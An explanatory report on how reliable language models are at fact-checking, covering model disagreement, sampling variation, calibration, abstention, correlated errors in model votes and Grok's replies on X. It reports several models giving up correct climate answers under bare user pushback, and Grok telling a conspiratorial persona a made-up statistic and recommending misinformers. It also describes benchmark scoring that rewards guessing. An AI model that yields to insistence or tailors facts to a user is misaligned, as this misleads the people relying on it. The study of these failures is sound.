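Exam questions avoid the problem of vague labels, because each has one correct answer. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Models with similar scores gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the questions, and the best models differed on 16% to 38%. Two models can have the same score but get different questions wrong. On these questions, disagreement sets a minimum error rate. If two models differ on 38% of them, at least one model is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 19%.

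These results make it unlikely that vague labels explain all of the disagreement in the Lenz study. But we can't use them to estimate how much the labels do explain, because exam questions are quite different from claims people see online.

Models can also reach different verdicts from the same evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three downloadable language models on scientific claims, alongside an older kind of program trained only to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Each language model read the same five sentences as the older program but agreed with it on 31% to 38% of the claims. When they disagreed, the language model was much more likely to be right (about 77% of the time, compared with about 13% for the older program).

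Models that are free to abstain also differ in how often they give a verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims, apparently without web search. GPT-4o reached no verdict on 43% of the claims and Llama 3.1 8B on 10%, so Llama gave a verdict where GPT-4o did not on at least 32% of them. GPT-4o also had the highest accuracy, 73% against Llama's 64%. The Lenz study does not capture this kind of disagreement because it required every model to choose a label.

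The choice of model can also change the results of research. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label large collections of text, and Yang and Wang repeated published studies in education and political science using different models to do the labelling. Switching models changed some estimated effects by more than 80%, and in some cases turned a positive effect into a negative one. A researcher who used a single model to measure how much misinformation people share could have the same problem. Repeating the analysis with a second model would be an easy way to check.

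## Why does the same model change its verdict?

A model can call a claim true one day and false the next because it picks its words partly at random, its search finds different pages, or the user words the question differently. Disagreement from the user has one of the largest measured effects. In a November 2026 study of 15 models, it lowered accuracy on climate questions by 31 to 35 percentage points.

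### Random sampling

A language model generates its verdict anew each time instead of looking up a stored one. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives "true" a probability of 70% and "false" 30% after reading a claim, it will answer "false" about three times in ten, even though the claim and the model haven't changed. Early words also affect later ones, so a reply that opens with "This is misleading because" will go on to give reasons why the claim is misleading.

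Developers can set the software to pick the most likely word every time, which removes most of this variation. The model in the example would then always answer "true", but that answer would be no better supported.

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of how often models get easy questions right every time, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when a family counted only if the model answered every version correctly on every attempt. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came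 first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

We should expect much of the fall, because if a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time.

The test shows that even the strongest models of late 2026 sometimes miss easy questions they are able to answer. Web search can't be the reason, because the models had no outside tools. But the test is a poor guide to how often verdicts change. Its prompts are puzzles, not news claims, and 73% of the wrong answers were about pictures. Kelly and colleagues also built the families only from questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the models probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary easy questions. Verdicts on politicians' claims could well vary more, though, because whether a claim is "Half True" or "Mostly False" is much less clear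 than the number of mugs in a picture.

### Different pages, in a different order

A model with web search bases its verdict partly on the search results, which change as sites publish new pages and search engines reorder old ones. Turning on search changed a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's labels in the first Lenz study, though random sampling alone would probably have changed some of them.

The order of the pages can matter even when the pages are the same. The software joins the retrieved passages into one long text, and models do not use every part of a long text equally well. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions along with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower when that document was in the middle than when it came first. In the worst case, the model did worse than with no documents.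 A fact-checking model may therefore give less weight to a decisive page in tenth place than to a weak one at the top. The effect is probably smaller today, because newer models handle long texts much better.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Most tests ask each question only once, so they can't detect verdicts that change from day to day. After its trial on live claims, Full Fact began putting the same questions to leading models every day, a project it describes in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The first results, published in October 2026 in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover ten weeks and 22 questions, which range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026), the benchmark tested five models.

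Full Fact's staff compared the answers with their own benchmark answers and scored them on five criteria:

| Criterion | What Full Fact looks for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Good sources, admitted uncertainty, and fact kept apart from opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, or a warning that it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer over time and across different wordings |
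| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without amplifying misinformation |

Full Fact calls the overall results mixed. The models were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. The Disrupts headline that chatbots "fail" is harsher than Full Fact's assessment.

The recurring problems were mostly about time and place. Models presented old information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. Models were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", and in one of them a model abandoned a coherent answer. Five models and 22 questions make 110 pairs, so if each case is one model being inconsistent on one question, a handful is a few per cent. That is reassuring, but a user who gets one of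 these answers can't tell that the model would answer differently on another day.

Asking a model the same question once a day can show that its answer changed, but not why. The cause might be random sampling, a new page in the search results or an unannounced update to the model. Asking the question 20 times within an hour would give a good estimate of how much the answers vary from random sampling alone. Any larger change between days would have to come from something else.

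A model can also be too consistent. If a benefit rate changes in week five and the model repeats the old figure until week ten, its answers are consistent but wrong half the time. Full Fact's timeliness criterion is meant to detect this, so a high consistency score means little unless the model is also scored on timeliness.

### The wording of the question

The wording of a prompt changes the probabilities of the words the model produces next, even when the claim in the prompt stays the same. The effects can be large, as they were when Xu left out the explanations of the labels and when Suzgun and colleagues put a false detail in the question.

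*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used 13,000 questions to test how 24 models handle claims that start with phrases such as "I believe" or "I know". In one task, a user states a belief and then asks the model whether the user holds it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

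Models did much better when the false belief was someone else's than when it was the speaker's own. Newer models were right about 95% of the time for "James believes" and 63% of the time for "I believe". The study also found that most models didn't firmly grasp that a person can believe something false but can't know it.

In the belief task, a model that answers "no, that is a myth" has recognized that the claim is false but has not answered whether the person believes it. This suggests that "I believe" does not make a model lose track of the truth, although these results are sometimes read that way. The error is close to the opposite of sycophancy. It matters for fact-checking mainly because it shows that changing "James" to "I" can change which question a model answers.

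### The language and the kind of question

A model can give a different verdict when it gets the same question in another language. Models learn from far more text in English than in Swahili, for example, and they do not simply work out an answer in one language and translate it. A government that controls much of what people publish in its language can make the verdicts differ more.

UNESCO and University College London (UCL) measured the effect in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. They tested up to 33 models on nine sets of climate and environmental questions, and Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that five of the models answered in 13 languages. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) gives these averages:

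| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 88.6% |
| Hindi and Bengali | 83.6% |
| Urdu | 81.4% |
| Swahili | 78.3% |

Spanish, French and Portuguese were close to English. The gap between English and Swahili was 10.3 percentage points, so on average a model was right in English and wrong in Swahili on at least one question in ten. The share is probably higher, since models will have got some other questions right only in Swahili. Suzgun and colleagues found a similar gap for Hindi in questions about the day's news, so web search does not remove the problem.

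Accuracy varied much more by type of question than by language. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly. They did almost as well on the effect of a single policy, such as a tax on coal, where the top score was 94.5% (InternetUA, *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату*, 2026). The strongest systems scored 71% to 77% when judging whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Of these tasks, this one is the closest to fact-checking, and its wrong answers are the hardest for a reader to spot.

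The models were worst at judging whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they got 33.8% of 656 policy questions right, while guessing would have got 33.3%. The reference answers came from En-ROADS, a program that simulates climate policies, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with the simulator's assumptions. But a score this close to chance suggests that the models had little basis for their answers, so a change of wording or random variation between runs could easily change their verdicts.

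### What the user has said about themselves

A chatbot reads the earlier messages in a conversation along with the latest question, and some also keep notes about the user from previous conversations. Anything users say about themselves can therefore affect a later answer on a different subject.

In November 2025, during the COP30 climate conference, the campaign group Global Witness tested whether chatbots answer differently depending on what users say about themselves. *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) describes how the group opened conversations with ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok as one of two invented users. One liked scientists, supported vaccines and lockdowns, and trusted mainstream media. The other disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 was not real, and trusted online influencers. Neither mentioned the climate. Global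 Witness then asked each chatbot the same seven questions in the same order.

Meta AI gave the conventional and conspiratorial users much the same answers. ChatGPT told the conspiratorial user the scientific consensus but also named some climate sceptics, warning that scientists dispute many of their claims. Grok changed the most. It gave the conventional user reasonable information, but told the conspiratorial user that the climate "crisis" was uncertain and recommended a list of "truth-tellers" that included known climate misinformers. It also said that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had projected a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030 under net zero. Global Witness searched for that projection and couldn't find it.

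Global Witness describes no repeated runs of its test, so random variation could explain some of the smaller differences, though hardly a shift as large as Grok's. Also, none of the seven questions asked whether a particular claim was true. One asked for people "who I can trust to tell me the truth about climate", and a user who has just said that he trusts influencers is more or less asking for them. The invented projection is more serious, because a user's trust in influencers doesn't justify giving him false statistics. It is good evidence that in late 2025 Grok could change its facts as well as its tone to suit a user.

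### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Leona Verdadero, who led the climate report for UNESCO, told reporters that models are "incentivised to agree with their user" and called this a design flaw.

UNESCO and UCL tested whether 15 models would change correct answers when challenged. The researchers first simply disagreed with a correct answer, then claimed to be experts, and finally offered made-up evidence. Every model changed correct answers, and some agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

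Each model abandoned some of its correct answers but kept most of them to the end. Kitson reports that the models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, and a fall of 31 to 35 points from there leaves 55% to 59%. Heath writes that every model gave up on providing correct answers after repeated prompting, but these figures don't support a total collapse.

News reports differ over a second figure. According to Kitson, eight out of 10 models changed their responses when users mildly disagreed. Global Issues, which carries the UN's own report, says that about eight in 10 of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. The UN's version fits the fall in accuracy of 31 to 35 points much better. Eighty per cent of that fall is 25 to 28 points, so a remark like "I don't think that is right" was enough to overturn roughly three in ten correct answers.

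That is still a very bad result, because the questions were about established science, which is well covered in training text, and the user gave no reason to change the answer. A model might change its answer more often on disputed political claims, where there is less evidence, but the study did not test this.

### Yielding to insistence, yielding to evidence

Some changes of verdict are improvements. Full Fact's earlier trial found fewer major errors after the organisation had published its fact-checks than before, and a model that ignored the new articles would have done worse. Researchers studying changes of verdict therefore have to ask what the model was responding to.

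A user who objects without giving a reason provides almost no evidence about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. A user who claims to be an expert provides slightly more, since experts are right more often, but anyone can make that claim. Invented evidence is the hardest to handle, because a model that can't look up a study has no way to tell that the user made it up. On an obscure subject, the model could reasonably become less certain, but one unfamiliar study should hardly affect its confidence about the main cause of climate change.

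The UNESCO and UCL test separates these cases fairly well because it applied them in order. About 80% of the concessions came at the first stage, before the user had claimed any expertise or offered any evidence, so most of the change it measured was harmful. But the test challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly, even though it would also keep its answer when a user correctly pointed out that its figures were two years old.

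A better test would start from wrong answers as well as right ones, and would respond to each with insistence alone in some conversations and with sound evidence in others. A good model would hold its position against insistence and move towards the evidence. Models trained only to be more stubborn would score better on the UNESCO and UCL test but do badly on this one.

Each of the other studies can be used to separate harmful changes from justified ones, but only in part. In Humanity's First Exam, nobody argues with the model or tells it anything new between attempts, so every change from right to wrong is harmful, but the model also never has a good reason to change its answer. In Global Witness's test, the conspiratorial user's beliefs about Covid-19 are not evidence about the climate, so any change in the facts Grok stated was also harmful, but a change in which aspects of the conference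 it described was not necessarily harmful. Of these studies, only Full Fact's benchmark follows models while the facts change. If Full Fact's staff update the benchmark answers on the day a policy changes, they can count a model's answer as correct if it changes with the policy and as a failure if it changes on any other day.

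## Do stated confidence or a vote of several models show which verdicts to trust?

Stated confidence and a vote of several models both help show which verdicts to trust, but less than people tend to assume. Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and on hard questions their confidence can be almost unrelated to whether they are right. A vote adds little because models often make the same mistakes. In a 2026 test, nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

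### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A chatbot that gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 75 of them right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers usually group a model's answers by confidence, calculate this gap for each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is called the expected calibration error.

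Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help anyone pick out the wrong verdicts. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong verdicts the same score. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

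Recent tests mostly find that models are overconfident. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues found that the most accurate of 15 leading models was not the best calibrated.

Neither of those studies was specifically about fact-checking. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had models judge claims from memory and state their confidence. The calibration error was about 24 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims and 39 points for GPT-4o mini on HoVER, a dataset whose claims require combining several facts.

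Calibration can look much better on easy claims. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims, most of them about settled matters. Its calibration error was about 2 points from memory and 1 point with web search. But GPT-5.4 was right on 97% to 98% of these claims, and a model that is nearly always both right and confident will have a small calibration error almost automatically.

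But stated confidence seems to be least informative on hard questions, where a user most needs it. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent models on 200 specialist medical questions, which they answered from memory. They got 31% to 58% right. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC, 0.61 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.87 on an easier set of medical questions. Three of the other models scored between 0.49 and 0.54. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than its right ones. Confidence scores from different models also aren't comparable, as the ratings in the Lenz study showed.

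### Word probabilities and repeated answers

Developers can also measure a model's confidence without asking for it, for example by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" as the next word. Wang and colleagues combined this with a test of the model's reasoning. They asked the model to explain a claim as if it were true, and again as if it were false. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model with the right information will name Canberra both times. If the two sets of explanations contradict each other, the claim gets a lower confidence score.

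In the tests described above, this lowered the calibration error from 24 to 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 39 to 21 for GPT-4o mini. Those are large improvements, but 21 points is still a large error. The scores were also useful for deciding when to search the web. With GPT-4o, the F1 score on false HoVER claims was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the most similar earlier system.

Chatbot users can't usually see word probabilities, but they can ask the same question several times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which 53 graduate students asked GPT-4.1 models each exam question 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but repeated itself less, and when it reached 80% agreement, it was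 wrong 36% of the time. That error rate fell to 28% when the students had GPT-4.1 mini reason step by step.

These are 2025 models and very hard questions, so the error rates would be lower for most news claims. But the weakness is general, because repeating a question exposes random variation in a model's answers, not a falsehood that the model has learned and will repeat consistently.

Other methods fail in cases that matter for fact-checking. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) splits an answer into single claims and scores each one, using repeated answers and the model's check of its own work. This improved calibration on ordinary factual questions but not on questions with a false premise, the kind people ask after reading a false story. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested methods based on word probabilities in many languages.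 All the methods were poor at separating true statements from false in languages with little training text.

### Abstention

A model can also avoid errors by declining to give a verdict, but this lowers its coverage, which is the share of claims that get a verdict. Selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right.

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from memory on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. GPT-4o was right on up to 89% of the claims for which it gave a definite verdict, but it sometimes gave definite verdicts on fewer than 40% of the claims. Llama 2 7B gave them on up to 88% of claims and was right about 60% of the time. On 100 claims, those rates would give GPT-4o about 36 right verdicts and 4 wrong ones, and Llama 53 right and 35 wrong. These counts are rough because the rates are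 extremes that may come from different prompts. Answering "false" every time would have been right on 59% of the claims, which is about the same as Llama's accuracy.

Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The comparison is weak because they measured confidence by how often a model gave a definite verdict, and they counted an answer containing "probably" as no verdict. Some of GPT-4o's missing verdicts may have been sensibly cautious answers that a reader could have used.

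Abstaining is only worthwhile if the model declines claims it would have got wrong. In Yang's test, a version of GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain" declined 6 of the 95 claims and made two errors on the rest. A simpler version with web search answered all 95 and also made two errors. Abstaining therefore didn't reduce the number of errors, although with so few there was little room for improvement.

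An example in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows a much better trade. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini avoided about two thirds of o4-mini's errors and lost almost no right answers.

### Why models guess

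The way tests are scored may explain why models don't decline to answer more often, even though declining can work well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only help. Developers compete on tests scored this way, so they have a reason to build models that guess. On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-thinking-mini by 24% to 22%. If each wrong answer lost a point, their scores per 100 questions would be −51 and −4, and guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

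Human feedback can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so training rewards confidence as well as accuracy.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. In the late 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, with 79% of questions right, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of wrong guesses. Both figures matter when choosing a model for fact-checking. The disappearance of refusals in NewsGuard's audits suggests that products can also change how often a model answers.

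### Why a vote can help

Suppose five judges each have a 70% chance of being right about a claim and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time, and more judges would raise this further. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. If all five make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as one judge. Voting can also lower accuracy: if independent judges each have a 40% chance of being right, as can happen with a false claim that most models judge to be true, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

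### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

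Part of this overlap comes from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People would probably make many of the same mistakes, but that doesn't make a vote of several models more reliable.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote was often still wrong.

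Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to judging a claim against evidence, although it isn't fact-checking. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth is

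*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding more models like these could never raise this above 2.6.

The panel was right on 72% of 1,000 items. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model reached 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On a similar set of sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right on 84%, compared with 78% for the panel.

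These comparisons slightly understate the benefit of voting, because no one knows in advance which model will be best. The nine models averaged about 67.5%, so the panel was 4 or 5 points better than a model picked at random. The reference answers were also the majority views of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

Picking models from different companies seems an obvious solution, but it does surprisingly little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 downloadable models judge true and false statements from memory. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. If two models each accept a share *p* of the false claims and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

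*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each model accepts 30% of false claims (*p* = 30%) and their errors are independent, both would accept 9% of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept about 17%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this only to 14%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 7%.

Those two correlations are averages for models of the same family and of different families. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text. Mixing families mattered less than the models' accuracy. It lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the internal activity, but raised it slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, with another.

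A program can do somewhat better than a simple vote by learning when to trust each model. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) tested such a program on questions where the options included a plausible falsehood and an answer such as "I don't know". The majority vote chose the falsehood 36% of the time, the best single model 34% and the program 26%. The program's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. At 80% to 90% confidence, the program was right 78% of the time and the best single model about 65%. Kohli had less success with smarter ways of counting votes, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

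### One judge, five votes or a tribunal

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a larger model, repeated answers or a division of roles does most to improve fact-checking. The comparison of models with 9 and 27 billion parameters (9B and 27B) described earlier was part of this test. Of the 300 AVeriTeC claims they used, the evidence supported 105, refuted 105, was insufficient for 45 and conflicted for 45. For each claim, every model received the same mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, usually eight. The models could not search the web, and the researchers turned reasoning off.

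The multi-role procedure, which they call a Tribunal, works in steps:

1. An "advocate" proposes findings that support or refute the claim, and a "challenger" looks for counter-evidence. Both must quote the passages.
2. Software checks that the quotations are really in the passages.
3. An "auditor" reads each quotation without being told what it is supposed to show, and judges whether it supports or refutes the claim.
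4. Software accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the original one and the finding passes some further rules. It then works out the verdict from the accepted findings, or abstains if there are none.

In the next table, a "decided" verdict is any verdict except "not enough information", and an abstention by the Tribunal counts as "not enough information".

| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Decided verdicts that were right |
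|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| One judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| One judge, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Five votes, Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% |

Four other Tribunals, with different models in different roles, were right on 153 to 164 claims.

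The number of decided verdicts varies widely but the last column varies little, so the procedures differed mainly in how often they abstained. For example, one claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the pair and their sentence but didn't name them. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, but the 27B model answered that there wasn't enough information.

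Whether the 27B model is worse than the 9B model depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. The 9B model gave 153 right decided verdicts and 50 wrong ones, and the 27B model gave 118 and 28. The larger model therefore gave 35 fewer right verdicts and 22 fewer wrong ones, which makes it the better choice if a wrong verdict does twice as much harm as a right one does good. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed the prompt with the 9B model, which may have favoured it, so the result is weak evidence that smaller models are better fact-checkers.

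The five votes all came from one model, the 9B judge, which read the same passages in five different orders. Voting got 10 more claims right than a single reading but took about five times the compute. The five answers agreed on 200 of the claims. On the other third, changing the order of the passages changed at least one answer.

The 9B Tribunal cost about as much as the vote but was right on 32 fewer claims. It abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had gotten right. Some abstentions came from rigid rules. For example, the evidence on a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP gave figures of 8% to 11%. Three of the single judges refuted the claim, but every Tribunal abstained. In one Tribunal, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but the software rejected this finding because the claim didn't mention a time period. The Tribunals were also right on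 none of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence.

The Tribunal did better as a second opinion. Using its verdict when it reached one, and the 9B judge's otherwise, gave the right answer on 195 claims, nearly the same number as the vote. The Tribunal also records quotations that a person can inspect, although a genuine quotation may not support the verdict.

Pavlíček and colleagues review earlier studies of debate between models, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In these studies, a majority vote on the first answers gives most of the improvement seen with debate, and models sometimes drop a right answer to join a wrong consensus.

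Using an auditor from another company didn't make the Tribunal's errors more independent. The 27B Qwen judge's errors were more similar to the Gemma judge's than to the smaller Qwen judge's. But 113 of the 27B judge's 141 wrong verdicts were "not enough information", so much of its overlap with the Gemma judge must have come from both wrongly giving that verdict, which does less harm than both accepting the same false claim.

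### When the evidence was missing

Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. A careful fact-checker would nearly always abstain in this case. The 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal reached a verdict on 38 claims with the 9B model in every role, and on 25 with the 27B model as auditor.

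When the 9B Tribunal checked the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, it quoted a passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365 as proof that the claim was false. The passage came from an unrelated story and had only the number in common with the claim. The software accepted the quotation because it was genuine.

Between 63% and 81% of the verdicts reached without the evidence matched the reference verdict. The models may have answered from memory, or some of the passages may have been relevant by chance. Either way, a user who saw a quotation attached to a verdict would have little reason to suspect that it was about something else. The larger model's tendency to withhold a verdict was an advantage here, although it had led it to miss many right answers when the evidence was present.

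### Asking several chatbots

If three chatbots give different verdicts on a claim, at least one of them is wrong, unless the claim is vague or the verdicts are only one step apart on the rating scale. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check the claim further before sharing it.

Agreement among models is harder to interpret. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of how people check articles that contain data, ten participants treated agreement among several tools as a sign that a result was right. Agreement was a useful sign on Kohli's panel, where the nine models were right 91% of the time when they all agreed. When they didn't, the published figures imply that the majority was right only about 63% of the time. But the nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 319 items where they agreed, and nine equally accurate models that made errors independently would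 almost never all be wrong together.

Chatbots with web search may also agree because they have read the same article. This may be why so many of them repeated the story about the Chinese cargo plane, which newspapers had published. Three chatbots that cite the same newspaper report are closer to one source than to three, so it helps to check their citations as well as their verdicts.

Another simple check is to ask the model about the opposite claim as well. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check can reveal an error even when no one knows the right answer. Depending on the test, it exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It can't catch a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

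## What happens when people ask Grok for fact-checks on X?

X users who doubt a post can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply and usually get a public verdict within a few minutes. In a study of replies from 2025, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A September 2026 revision of the study, based on more posts, found a much smaller gap. Grok can still give contradictory answers about breaking news within a minute.

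### A public answer in the thread

X added Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI developed, to its conversation threads in March 2025. A user replies to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly below. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) measured a median wait of 2.7 minutes in the first three months. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median of 59 seconds in early 2026.

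Grok can draw on posts on X and on news sites, but most of its replies give the reader little to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30% of the replies named a source or gave a link, 60% mentioned only unnamed reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence.

Grok's replies are public, but few people see them. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, so the main reader is usually the person who asked.

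### The retreat from professional fact-checking

*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that in the late 2010s and early 2020s, Facebook and Twitter used software to find suspicious posts and outside fact-checkers to verify them. In January 2021, Twitter, now X, launched Birdwatch, which became Community Notes. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers and adopt a similar system. Meta has made this change in the United States, where TikTok also introduced its own version, Footnotes, in 2025.

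Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, list the usual justifications for the change, including how few claims professionals can check, alleged political bias and falling public trust. They also interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who mostly saw community notes as a useful addition to their work but not a replacement. The fact-checkers thought notes worked well for simple errors but were too slow and too rarely displayed on divisive subjects. They have a professional interest in this question, but X's data support them on speed and coverage.

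Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. By October, 84.4% of the posts had no Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one on display. When a note was eventually displayed, it appeared before the first question to Grok in only 5.7% of cases.

### How many people ask, and about what

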